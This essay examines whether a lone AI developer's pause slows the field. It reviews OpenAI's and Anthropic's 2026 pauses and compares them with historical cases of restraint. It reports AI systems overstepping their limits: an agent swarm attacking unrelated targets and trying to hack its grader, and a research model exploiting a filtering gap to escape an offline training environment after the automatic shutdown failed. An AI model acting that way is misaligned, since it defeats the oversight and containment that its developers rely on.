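One of OpenAI's two reasons to slow down in the summer of 2026 was the Hugging Face incident, which it disclosed in July. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then restored the work piece by piece.

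The other reason was a new model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the policy had already committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level, so the pause wasn't entirely a free choice that summer.

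On 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind remained on hold, with no start date. Fortune called this the first time that OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. The company continued smaller training runs, partly to find out, before starting the largest run, how its models would behave.

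OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" without putting a figure on them. It does give one for the new monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A fixed supply of chips can therefore support only 1/1.2, or 83%, as much of that work as before. If a developer's computing power grows fourfold a year, making up the difference takes

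12 × ln(1.2) / ln(4) ≈ 1.6 months

or about seven weeks. Only part of OpenAI's work needs this monitoring, so the average delay is shorter, but the safeguards may still cost more time than the two-week pause that OpenAI used to install them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost directly to its customers.

The pause may also have helped OpenAI keep its researchers. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Going faster doesn't always benefit a developer that depends on people who can leave for a rival.

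The delay to Astra was brief. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and would need stronger safeguards for release. By 11 September it was on sale as GPT-6 Astra, no more than five weeks after OpenAI had first raised the alarm. People used it so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI evidently hadn't lost its customers by waiting. But GPT-6 Astra wasn't first in Epoch AI's software engineering ranking that month, so a rival had already matched or passed some of the capabilities OpenAI had delayed releasing.

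### The September pause and a shelved model

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models got out of a training environment that was supposed to be offline. While trying to answer a research question, it found a gap in the network's filtering that let it contact an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The rules OpenAI had announced in August required staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. After a two-week pause and a month of further work, OpenAI could detect an escape quickly but couldn't reliably end one.

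This time it paused more of its work, suspending training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. It also decided not to continue training the model that had escaped and planned a fresh run with better alignment, so it lost some finished work as well as time. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

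During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it may also lead the agent to treat a security barrier as an obstacle to overcome.

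Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. Customers waited at most two months longer for an improved model and could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether or when a rival matched it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day OpenAI shelved the model, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would turn an occasional pause after an accident into a routine check, but wouldn't necessarily slow development much. Five weeks after training resumed, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity.

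### What rivals did in the meantime

OpenAI's rivals also had accidents that summer. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July. In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation's system after a testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). The table lists the main events at OpenAI alongside what others did and wrote.

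| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| July | Discloses the Hugging Face incident and restricts research | Anthropic discloses three incidents and pauses outside cyber tests |
| 28 July | Endorses "Pacing the Frontier" | Anthropic endorses it too; staff at Google and Meta also sign |
| 7 August | Pauses some work on Astra | Meta has disclosed its own incident that week |
| 14 August | | Anthropic argues that its safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
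| 18 August | Reports a two-week pause and keeps its largest run on hold | |
| 1 September | Confirms that Astra is at the Critical level | Anthropic's own pauses become public; it releases Fable 5.1 |
| By 11 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra; Altman discusses a joint pause with staff | |
| 12–13 September | Altman responds favourably to Amodei | Amodei calls for slower development |
| 20 September | Pauses training and evaluation of its top models | |
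| 28 September | Shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 1 October | Ends the pause | Google publishes a safety report on Gemini 4 Argon later that month |
| November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro on the 4th and Z.AI releases GLM-5.4 on the 23rd |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman propose limits on superintelligence | Anthropic announces a delay to its next model |

"Pacing the Frontier" calls for tools to control the pace of AI development but not for a stop or pause, as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted, OpenAI said it expected the world to need pacing "at some point in the future", although it was already restricting its own research clusters.

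Anthropic endorsed the statement too, but two and a half weeks later it argued in a 186-page report that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. OpenAI announced its own pause four days after that. This seemed to reverse the two companies' positions, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious in public.

Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that after its July incidents, Anthropic stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Some environments were still on hold at the start of September, so part of Anthropic's training must have been paused when it published its August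 report. Anthropic can argue that it never paused a whole model, but the August report still made the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI look larger than it was.

Anthropic might have paused some training and strengthened its safeguards even if OpenAI had never paused. Its pauses followed its own incidents, and it used the time for much the same work as OpenAI, adding real-time monitoring and strengthening the sealed environments in which its models train. The order in which the two companies disclosed their pauses makes it look as though Anthropic copied OpenAI, as does the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

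Anthropic may have slowed down because OpenAI did, which would mean that leakage was negative and that a developer's restraint is more powerful than most people in the industry believe. But it seems more likely that both slowed down in August because their models had misbehaved, in which case the events are not evidence about leakage. OpenAI's announcement may still have influenced Anthropic's decision to tell the public, because admitting to a pause is easier when a rival has just done so.

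OpenAI's accident may have influenced other developers more than its restraint did. Amodei concludes that the field must slow down, partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because AI is increasingly helping to build its successors. He urges every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whatever its rivals did. By late November these evaluators had started work, and the White House had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

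Discussing a joint slowdown also carried legal risk. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, and he publicly supported Amodei's proposal. TechSpot reports that this support had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit by 27 September.

### How much a few weeks can reveal

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year. Even if OpenAI had stopped all progress during both pauses, the loss would have been

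14 × 25 / 365 ≈ 1 point

That is much less than the uncertainty in a single model's score, so nobody could detect a pause of this length from test results. OpenAI's real loss was probably smaller, because it continued other research.

Rivals also had almost no time to react. OpenAI reported the August pause after the fact. It announced the September pause about five days after the pause began, and ended it within a week of the announcement. Even a competitor trying to exploit the pauses could hardly have planned and finished a new training run before they ended. The releases in the table therefore show that rivals carried on, but not whether they would have sped up if they had expected OpenAI to pause for a year.

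The pauses are still evidence against the strongest version of the companies' argument, that competition means no lab can slow down alone. OpenAI did so twice, then withheld a finished model while preparing to sell shares to the public. It still released one of the strongest models in the world in November. Leading developers can evidently hold back for a few weeks, and perhaps a couple of months, when they think the danger is serious enough.

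The 2026 pauses may have been bearable because they were so short. A 25-day pause lasts about half as long as a developer typically stays in first place. During a six-month pause, rivals would make several releases, and each one would give the paused company's customers, staff and investors another reason to leave. Shared incidents also made the 2026 pauses less damaging than they would normally be, because Anthropic was spending some of the same weeks on repairs.

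It is also unclear whether the pauses were long enough. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that pacing should mean giving a lab "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay. By that standard, the August pause did too little, since the shutdown system failed a month later. Freedman told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend partly on market pressure and partly on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment. A company that can't tell whether its model is safe has no clear point at which to end a pause, and competition pushes it to decide that it has done enough.

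### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's announcement on 30 November is a better test of one developer's restraint. The company postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents this and several other steps as voluntary first moves towards the laws Amodei wants. According to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Amodei said publicly that no security incident had prompted the delay, so this time a shared accident can't easily explain it.

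Anthropic wants to use the delay to protect its model weights against theft and improve alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff off reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference. The transfer may slow capability research even after the new training run begins. Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

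The delay doesn't affect any model that customers can already use, so any commercial cost will come later, if the next model is late. At its recent pace, the frontier advances about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index in six weeks. That is a small gap, but it could decide which developer leads for part of 2027.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. If it produced such a model every three months, the wait would take up about 15% of each cycle. Researchers could presumably still use the previous model during the wait, so the loss would be smaller than 15% unless the new model was far better. The rule is meant to limit the kind of head start that could compound. It would slow every cycle slightly, whereas the six-week delay happens once.

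Amodei's campaign may also be self-interested. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected in September that Anthropic was already winning the race and shouldn't set its speed. A leader gains if everyone slows down together, because its rivals then have less chance to overtake it. But that objection applies to the joint rules Amodei wants, whereas a delay that only Anthropic observes gives its rivals six weeks to catch up. Anthropic could still be delaying to help get those rules passed or to improve its reputation, and Amodei openly describes the delay as a demonstration of the principles he wants legislators to adopt.

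He doesn't intend it as a step towards stopping. He describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also concedes that a leading company can pull others towards better practices but speeds up the field by being ahead. The November delay reduces that acceleration only if OpenAI and Google don't use the six weeks to move further ahead.

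Altman and Brockman published their own essay later the same day, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such proposals require very little of OpenAI, so postponing a training run or moving researchers to safety work while Anthropic waits would be a better sign of its reaction. Anthropic plans to extend the delay if its safety work isn't ready in January. A longer delay would give rivals time to change their plans and outsiders a chance to see what they decide.

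## What the history of other technologies shows

AI developers have so far held back for weeks or months at a time, which is too short to tell whether restraint lasts. Older technologies have longer records, which also contain the best evidence for the view that it hardly matters who holds back, because somebody else will soon invent the same thing.

### Inventions that several people made

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), Ogburn and Thomas collected 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor, although nobody can know in advance what it will be.

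According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that a discovery made by only one person is the exception that needs explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, but other scientists made the same discoveries.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also qualified the idea that discoveries are inevitable. He pointed out that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others worked on it and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely by a given date. He warned that if funders keep cutting the number of scientists working on a problem to avoid "wasteful duplication", the discovery "may become anything but inevitable",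 at least for a time. Likewise, in the simple race between firms, a result that looks certain with five firms may take far longer with one.

He thought similarly about genius. Other scientists would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but it would have taken many of them, so he called a genius the "functional equivalent" of a considerable array of lesser scientists. Likewise, a leading firm's rivals could replace it, but only if there were enough of them.

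### How often somebody else has the same idea

Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of multiple discoveries prove only that they can happen, because the lists leave out everything that one person found alone. Surveys of whole fields give much lower rates than the lists suggest. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had beaten them to the result of their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where teams register their protein models before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. For American patents, the figure is about 0.02%.

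These rates can be turned into a rough estimate of how long the world would wait if the discoverer gave up. If somebody else finds the idea with probability *p* in any year, the chance that nobody has found it after *t* years is

P = (1 − p)ᵗ

If an abandoned idea has a 2–3% chance of being discovered each year, the chance that it remains undiscovered after 20 years is 54–67%. Clancy expects the annual rate to be much higher for ideas that look important beforehand, because they attract more people. The most popular group of proteins, for instance, gets almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. At 10% a year, the chance that nobody finds the idea within 20 years falls to 12%. Discovery is then close to inevitable, but half the time it would still take more than six years.

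Clancy thinks the ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. OpenAI's early bet on scale fits this description better than anything a frontier developer is building now, because by 2026 the whole industry could see which capabilities were worth having. A leading developer is therefore probably easier to replace today than OpenAI was then.

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) examined about 190 major inventions from between 1800 and 1970 and found that 105 had attracted more than one serious attempt or workable description. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one inventor succeeded or came close. This proportion hardly varied over the period or between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

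The remaining 118 inventions each had only one known successful inventor, which is a lot of exceptions to Merton's theory. But people stop trying to invent a thing once they can buy it, so most of these inventions would probably have had a second inventor eventually if the first had not succeeded.

Potter's cases also include some long gaps between inventors. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent on a kind of transistor in 1926, when nobody had the materials to build one, and Bell Labs didn't file its own until 1948. Inventors proposed or built electric telegraphs in 1804, 1809 and 1816, before Samuel Morse began work on his in 1832, apparently without knowing about them. Some apparent multiples weren't independent. Thomas Hancock, for example, developed his vulcanization process after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

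### The argument that AI's future is already written

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, use this history to make the strongest recent argument for inevitability. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) starts from the fact that technologies depend on earlier ones. People couldn't build telescopes, for example, until they knew how to grind lenses. The essay concludes that humanity discovers a "tech tree" that it didn't design and can't rearrange.

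The paper argues that inventions appear soon after they become possible. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. The paper estimates that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

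Separate societies converge on similar technologies and institutions, which some writers take as a sign that a problem often has only one efficient solution. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed apart for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, cities laid out on grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

Barnett and colleagues think people can restrain a technology only when a good substitute exists or the benefits are slow to arrive. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but many built nuclear weapons because nothing else was nearly as powerful. Human cloning would take decades to give anybody an advantage, so one generation without it is little evidence that the restraint will last. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and America's restrictions on encryption both failed.

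They argue that AI is like nuclear weapons in this respect, because machines could in principle do any task and a country without them would fall far behind. They also argue that machines that work alone will outcompete tools that help people. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms unattended. They conclude that full automation will come whatever anyone does, and that the only real choice is whether to speed it up.

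The essay concedes that delaying or regulating a technology "may be possible", which is its most important point for a question about one developer. Even its own example leaves considerable room for delay. GPT-4 was trained two years after it became feasible, a gap several times as long as open-weight models typically took to catch up in 2026.

### Replies to the argument

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, answers Mechanize section by section. He agrees that some technologies must precede others but denies that this determines what people build next. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. They had no animals to pull carts, which is the usual explanation, but they could have used handcarts, and the Incas loaded their cargo onto llamas' backs. The Romans' recipe for concrete was lost for nearly two millennia.

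Drago's best example of steering is renewable energy. Governments and investors funded it while it was still uncompetitive, and it became a cheap alternative to fossil fuels, which once had no good substitute. So a substitute can exist because people decided to develop it, though Barnett and colleagues treat its existence as a fact about the technology. But developing renewable energy took decades and money from many governments, so it is weak evidence that one company could do the same.

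Drago also argues that choices such as Google's publication of the Transformer and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT brought general intelligence decades closer. The estimates for GPT-3 and ChatGPT range from a few months to a year or two, which makes "decades" hard to believe.

His stronger objection is that the argument is unfalsifiable, because its supporters can judge whether a technology offered a decisive advantage by whether people developed it. Barnett and colleagues could answer this by stating beforehand which technologies are decisive and how quickly they bring benefits. They do so for AI, but they explained cloning only after the fact.

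Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objects that the argument treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent. He thinks a civilization that learned to act deliberately could choose which technologies to develop, and that AI might help it do so. He also suspects that people who have staked their careers and fortunes on automation will find it hard to see that they have a choice. That may well be true of Mechanize, whose essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job, but having a motive to believe the argument doesn't make it false.

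A reader can accept the whole prediction and still reject the advice. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller, who describes himself as more of a technological determinist than most, complains that the essay offers "no evidence or argument" that a highly automated world will be good by default. Getting from "this will happen" to "we should hasten it" requires believing that sooner is at least as good as later. If safety research needs time, a few years' delay could be very valuable even though the same technology would eventually be built.

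The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a more careful version of determinism in 2015, which he called military–economic adaptationism. People have many choices about technology, but competition puts some choices at a disadvantage. A country that rejects a powerful weapon may lose a war, and one that rejects a productive machine may fall behind in trade. Over time, the countries that remain are mostly those that adopted both, even if nobody wanted that outcome.

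The pressure to adopt a new technology depends on how intense the competition is and how soon the technology confers an advantage. This is why choices can matter over shorter periods even though their effects seem to disappear over centuries. Japan restricted contact with foreigners from the 1630s and could do without most of the next two centuries' improvements in European weapons, until American warships arrived in 1853.

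The two considerations have opposite implications for AI developers. Frontier AI involves a handful of companies over a few years, a small enough scale for individual decisions to matter. But a frontier developer faces competition within weeks, when a rival releases a better model, whereas competition took two centuries to reach Japan.

### Arrival, form and safety

Multiple discovery is good evidence that a technology will arrive eventually, and sometimes that it would have arrived at nearly the same time without its inventor, but it is much weaker evidence about anything else. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for his telephone patent on the same day in 1876 that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. Without Bell, the telephone would have arrived hardly any later. But his patent determined who owned the industry, after a lawsuit that cost Bell Telephone and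 Western Union millions of dollars.

Nuclear power is a better example of how much a technology's form and risks can vary, even when countries develop it at about the same time. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States all connected their first nuclear power stations to the grid between 1954 and 1957. The Soviet reactor used graphite and water, the British one used graphite and gas, and the American one, which grew out of a submarine programme, used ordinary water under pressure. In the large Soviet reactors that followed, the chain reaction could speed up when the cooling water boiled away, which contributed to the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. In the American design, losing the water slows the reaction.

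People also discover safety measures independently, but often only after an accident. Miners had carried open flames underground for centuries when an explosion killed 92 people at Felling colliery in north-east England in 1812. By the end of 1815, William Clanny, Humphry Davy and George Stephenson had each developed a safety lamp. An AI developer that works on a danger before it has caused an accident may therefore be harder to replace than one that works on the next obvious capability.

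### Keeping fission secret

Nuclear fission is also the best-known case of scientists trying to withhold a discovery. News that German chemists had split the uranium atom reached the United States in January 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms in a chain reaction and perhaps cause an enormous explosion.

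On 2 February 1939 Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the leading nuclear physicist in France. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls proposing that British, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if a chain reaction looked possible. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn, working at Columbia University, detected the neutrons that such a reaction would need. Joliot's group found them independently and sent its result to *Nature* five days later.

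Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* reports that leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing, but the French physicist Joliot refused, apparently because an American journal had already printed a letter on the subject. The Americans then published too. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French group's estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, and two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth told the German War Ministry that the new physics might lead to an explosive of unprecedented power. Germany would probably have recognized this possibility without the French paper, since its own chemists had discovered fission.

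In 1940, Szilard tried again to keep a result from being published. Enrico Fermi had measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons and found that the rate was low enough for a reactor to use it. Graphite was far easier to obtain than heavy water, the main alternative. Fermi wanted to publish, but their senior colleague George Pegram sided with Szilard, and the measurement stayed secret.

In Germany, Walther Bothe got a value more than twice as high as Fermi's, probably because impurities in his graphite absorbed neutrons, and he concluded that graphite wouldn't work. Two of Joliot's former colleagues, who had moved to Cambridge, made a similar mistake. They were on the Allied side and could check their result against Fermi's, but Bothe could not. Germany then relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly attacked.

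This case is about as close to a controlled comparison as history gets, but historians still disagree about what the secrecy achieved. On the traditional account, it kept Germany from taking its best route to a reactor. Mark Walker has argued that German officials knew purer graphite might work and chose heavy water because it looked cheaper. Germany also gave its project far fewer resources than the United States did, so it would probably have had no bomb by 1945 whichever account is right.

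Secrecy also risked alerting rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers about fission, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

The 1939 attempt at secrecy failed because several laboratories could reach the result and any one of them could publish it. In 1940 only one group had the figure and only a few people had to agree to withhold it, so the attempt succeeded.

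### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes or new antibiotic resistance might escape from a laboratory. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique a year earlier and were among the people best placed to do the experiments they were giving up.

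Laboratories in other countries joined the pause, and nobody has documented a clear violation. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that increased with the risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would remain off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made a version of these precautions a condition of its grants.

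Scientists who broke the pause would have gained little unless they published, and publishing would have exposed the breach. Waiting was also easy, because the pause lasted only about seven months, covered a few types of experiment and delayed nobody's product. Compliance weakened once there was money to be made. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with approved DNA.

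Berg and many other scientists remember Asilomar as proof that researchers can govern themselves. The historian Susan Wright argues that the organisers narrowed the discussion to laboratory accidents, leaving out biological weapons and the wider uses of genetic engineering, and so helped scientists keep control of the rules. Both views can be right, since a group can faithfully follow its own rules after choosing which questions they cover. It is hard to say whether the pause prevented any harm, because the feared accidents never happened and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years.

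### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont is a closer parallel to a frontier developer, because it was a large company with competitors. It made about half of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) sold in the United States and about a quarter of the world's. These chemicals cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light.

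DuPont disputed the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer, but promised in 1975 newspaper advertisements to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs threatened health. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, while most European producers kept making them. DuPont looked for substitutes during those years, then largely stopped around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely.

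In September 1986, after British scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman still told three senators that the evidence didn't justify stopping production. Less than three weeks later, after an international panel reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs.

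If DuPont had stopped making CFCs in 1986, rivals could have taken over much of its business. If they had replaced only a quarter of its output, about the average leakage for carbon emissions, world production would have fallen by 19%. The Montreal Protocol committed industrial countries to halving their use, and later amendments moved the deadline for a complete phase-out up to 1996. DuPont probably achieved more by dropping its opposition to a common rule than it could have by leaving the market.

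DuPont's motives are still in dispute. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe have argued that the company expected to gain from regulation. DuPont was well placed to make substitutes for CFCs, but they cost several times as much, so few customers would buy them until governments restricted CFCs. Others doubt that DuPont had much of a lead after cutting its research, and give more weight to the scientific evidence or the threat of strict American rules that wouldn't apply to foreign competitors. Under all these explanations, a global rule was more attractive to DuPont than acting alone.

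DuPont could also afford the change because CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, roughly 2% of its revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have no other large business to rely on.

Enforcement was easier than it would be for AI, because CFCs end up in the air, where scientists can measure them, and an undeclared training run leaves no trace there. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell again soon afterwards.

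### Police facial recognition

The murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020 led to protests across the United States and renewed criticism of facial recognition, which had made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces in several tests. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of its system, which it later extended indefinitely. The next day Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed its use.

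The companies gave up little by withdrawing. Microsoft said it hadn't been selling facial recognition to American police departments, and specialist firms such as NEC, Idemia and DataWorks Plus already supplied many of them. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a false match by a system from DataWorks Plus.

Those suppliers stayed in the market. Clearview AI, which had built a database of billions of photographs from the internet, said publicly that it would stay, and in 2021 it reported that about 3,100 American police agencies were using its product. IBM's own withdrawal had limits. In 2023 it won a British government contract for a biometrics system that included facial recognition for the police, and it considered the contract consistent with its promise.

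This case is too recent for historians to have settled views. Sceptics see the withdrawals as publicity by companies with little to lose. Campaigners can reply that the announcements made it easier to argue for local bans, and Boston and Portland both passed one later that year. But San Francisco had passed its ban in 2019, before any of the companies withdrew, and Congress passed no national law in the four years after they did.

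### What the cases have in common

The table treats the two attempts at nuclear secrecy as separate cases, because their conditions were so different.

| Case | Capable actors | Could others see a defection? | Substitute | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | Several laboratories in at least three countries | Yes, on publication | None that gave the same scientific credit | Only after war began |
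| Graphite figure, 1940 | One group with a reliable result | Yes, on publication | Sharing the figure privately with allies | American wartime secrecy |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Dozens of laboratories | Mostly, because credit required publication | Other experiments, then weakened bacteria | Conditions on NIH grants from 1976 |
| CFCs, 1986–88 | A few large producers and some smaller ones | Yes, through trade figures and air samples | Costlier chemicals within several years | Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987 |
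| Police facial recognition, 2020 | Many vendors | Often not, because police didn't always disclose its use | Rival vendors' products, immediately | No national law |

Restraint is easier when few people have to agree, but small numbers weren't enough in 1939, when one refusal ended physicists' agreement to withhold fission research. Dozens of laboratories kept to the pause on recombinant DNA research, so larger groups can also succeed if they lose little by waiting and can easily see when someone cheats.

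Substitutes can help users abandon a harmful technology, or let them keep using it without a particular supplier. A safer chemical let refrigerator makers stop using CFCs, while a rival's face-matching software let police departments carry on as before. AI customers have many substitutes for any one supplier, as the Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic showed, but no obvious substitute for highly capable AI itself.

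In all three cases where restraint held, a binding rule followed. The rules may not be why it held, because governments find it easier to pass rules that the main companies or scientists already accept. DuPont changed its position before the treaty and began its phase-out afterward, so restraint and regulation probably strengthened each other. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effects of the four conditions.

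At the end of 2026, few developers can build frontier AI, which favours restraint. But outsiders can't easily see their training runs, developers lose a lot by waiting, and no binding rule covers the pace of development. Under these conditions, the short pauses of 2026 look more like the beginning of the recombinant DNA case, while a pause of a year or more would look more like the case of police facial recognition.

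### The cases people remember

These cases are all famous, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts to restrain a technology succeeded. If half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures became well known, a reader would hear of ten successes and eight failures, and the success rate would appear to be 56% instead of 20%. People still praise Asilomar every year, but few remember the companies that gave up a product that a competitor then sold.

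The evidence for inevitability has the opposite bias. Ogburn and Thomas could list only inventions that somebody had made, and Potter started from a list of inventions that had changed history. A technology that restraint had kept from being developed at all would appear in neither list. Critics of inevitability can't count such technologies either, so nobody knows how large the bias is.

The missing cases could include some of the most effective restraint. A laboratory that dropped a dangerous idea its rivals never thought of would have had more influence than DuPont did, and nobody outside the laboratory would know.

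## What each estimate implies for a promise made alone

Before a developer promises to pause, it has to guess what its nearest rival would do in the meantime. Suppose the leader is *T* months from some capability and pauses for *P* months. Its rival is *G* months behind and works at 1 − *d* of its former speed, so *d* is 0.2 if the rival slows by a fifth and −0.1 if it speeds up by a tenth. The leader now arrives after T + P months and the rival after (T + G) / (1 − d). The earlier of the two sets the date, so the first arrival slips by the smaller of

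P and (T + G) / (1 − d) − T

The table uses a leader six months from a capability, a rival four months behind it and a pause of 12 months.

| What the rival does | First arrival, in months from now | Delay in months | Who arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up by a tenth | 9.1 | 3.1 | The rival |
| Carries on as before | 10 | 4 | The rival |
| Slows by a fifth | 12.5 | 6.5 | The rival |
| Pauses for 12 months too | 18 | 12 | The leader |

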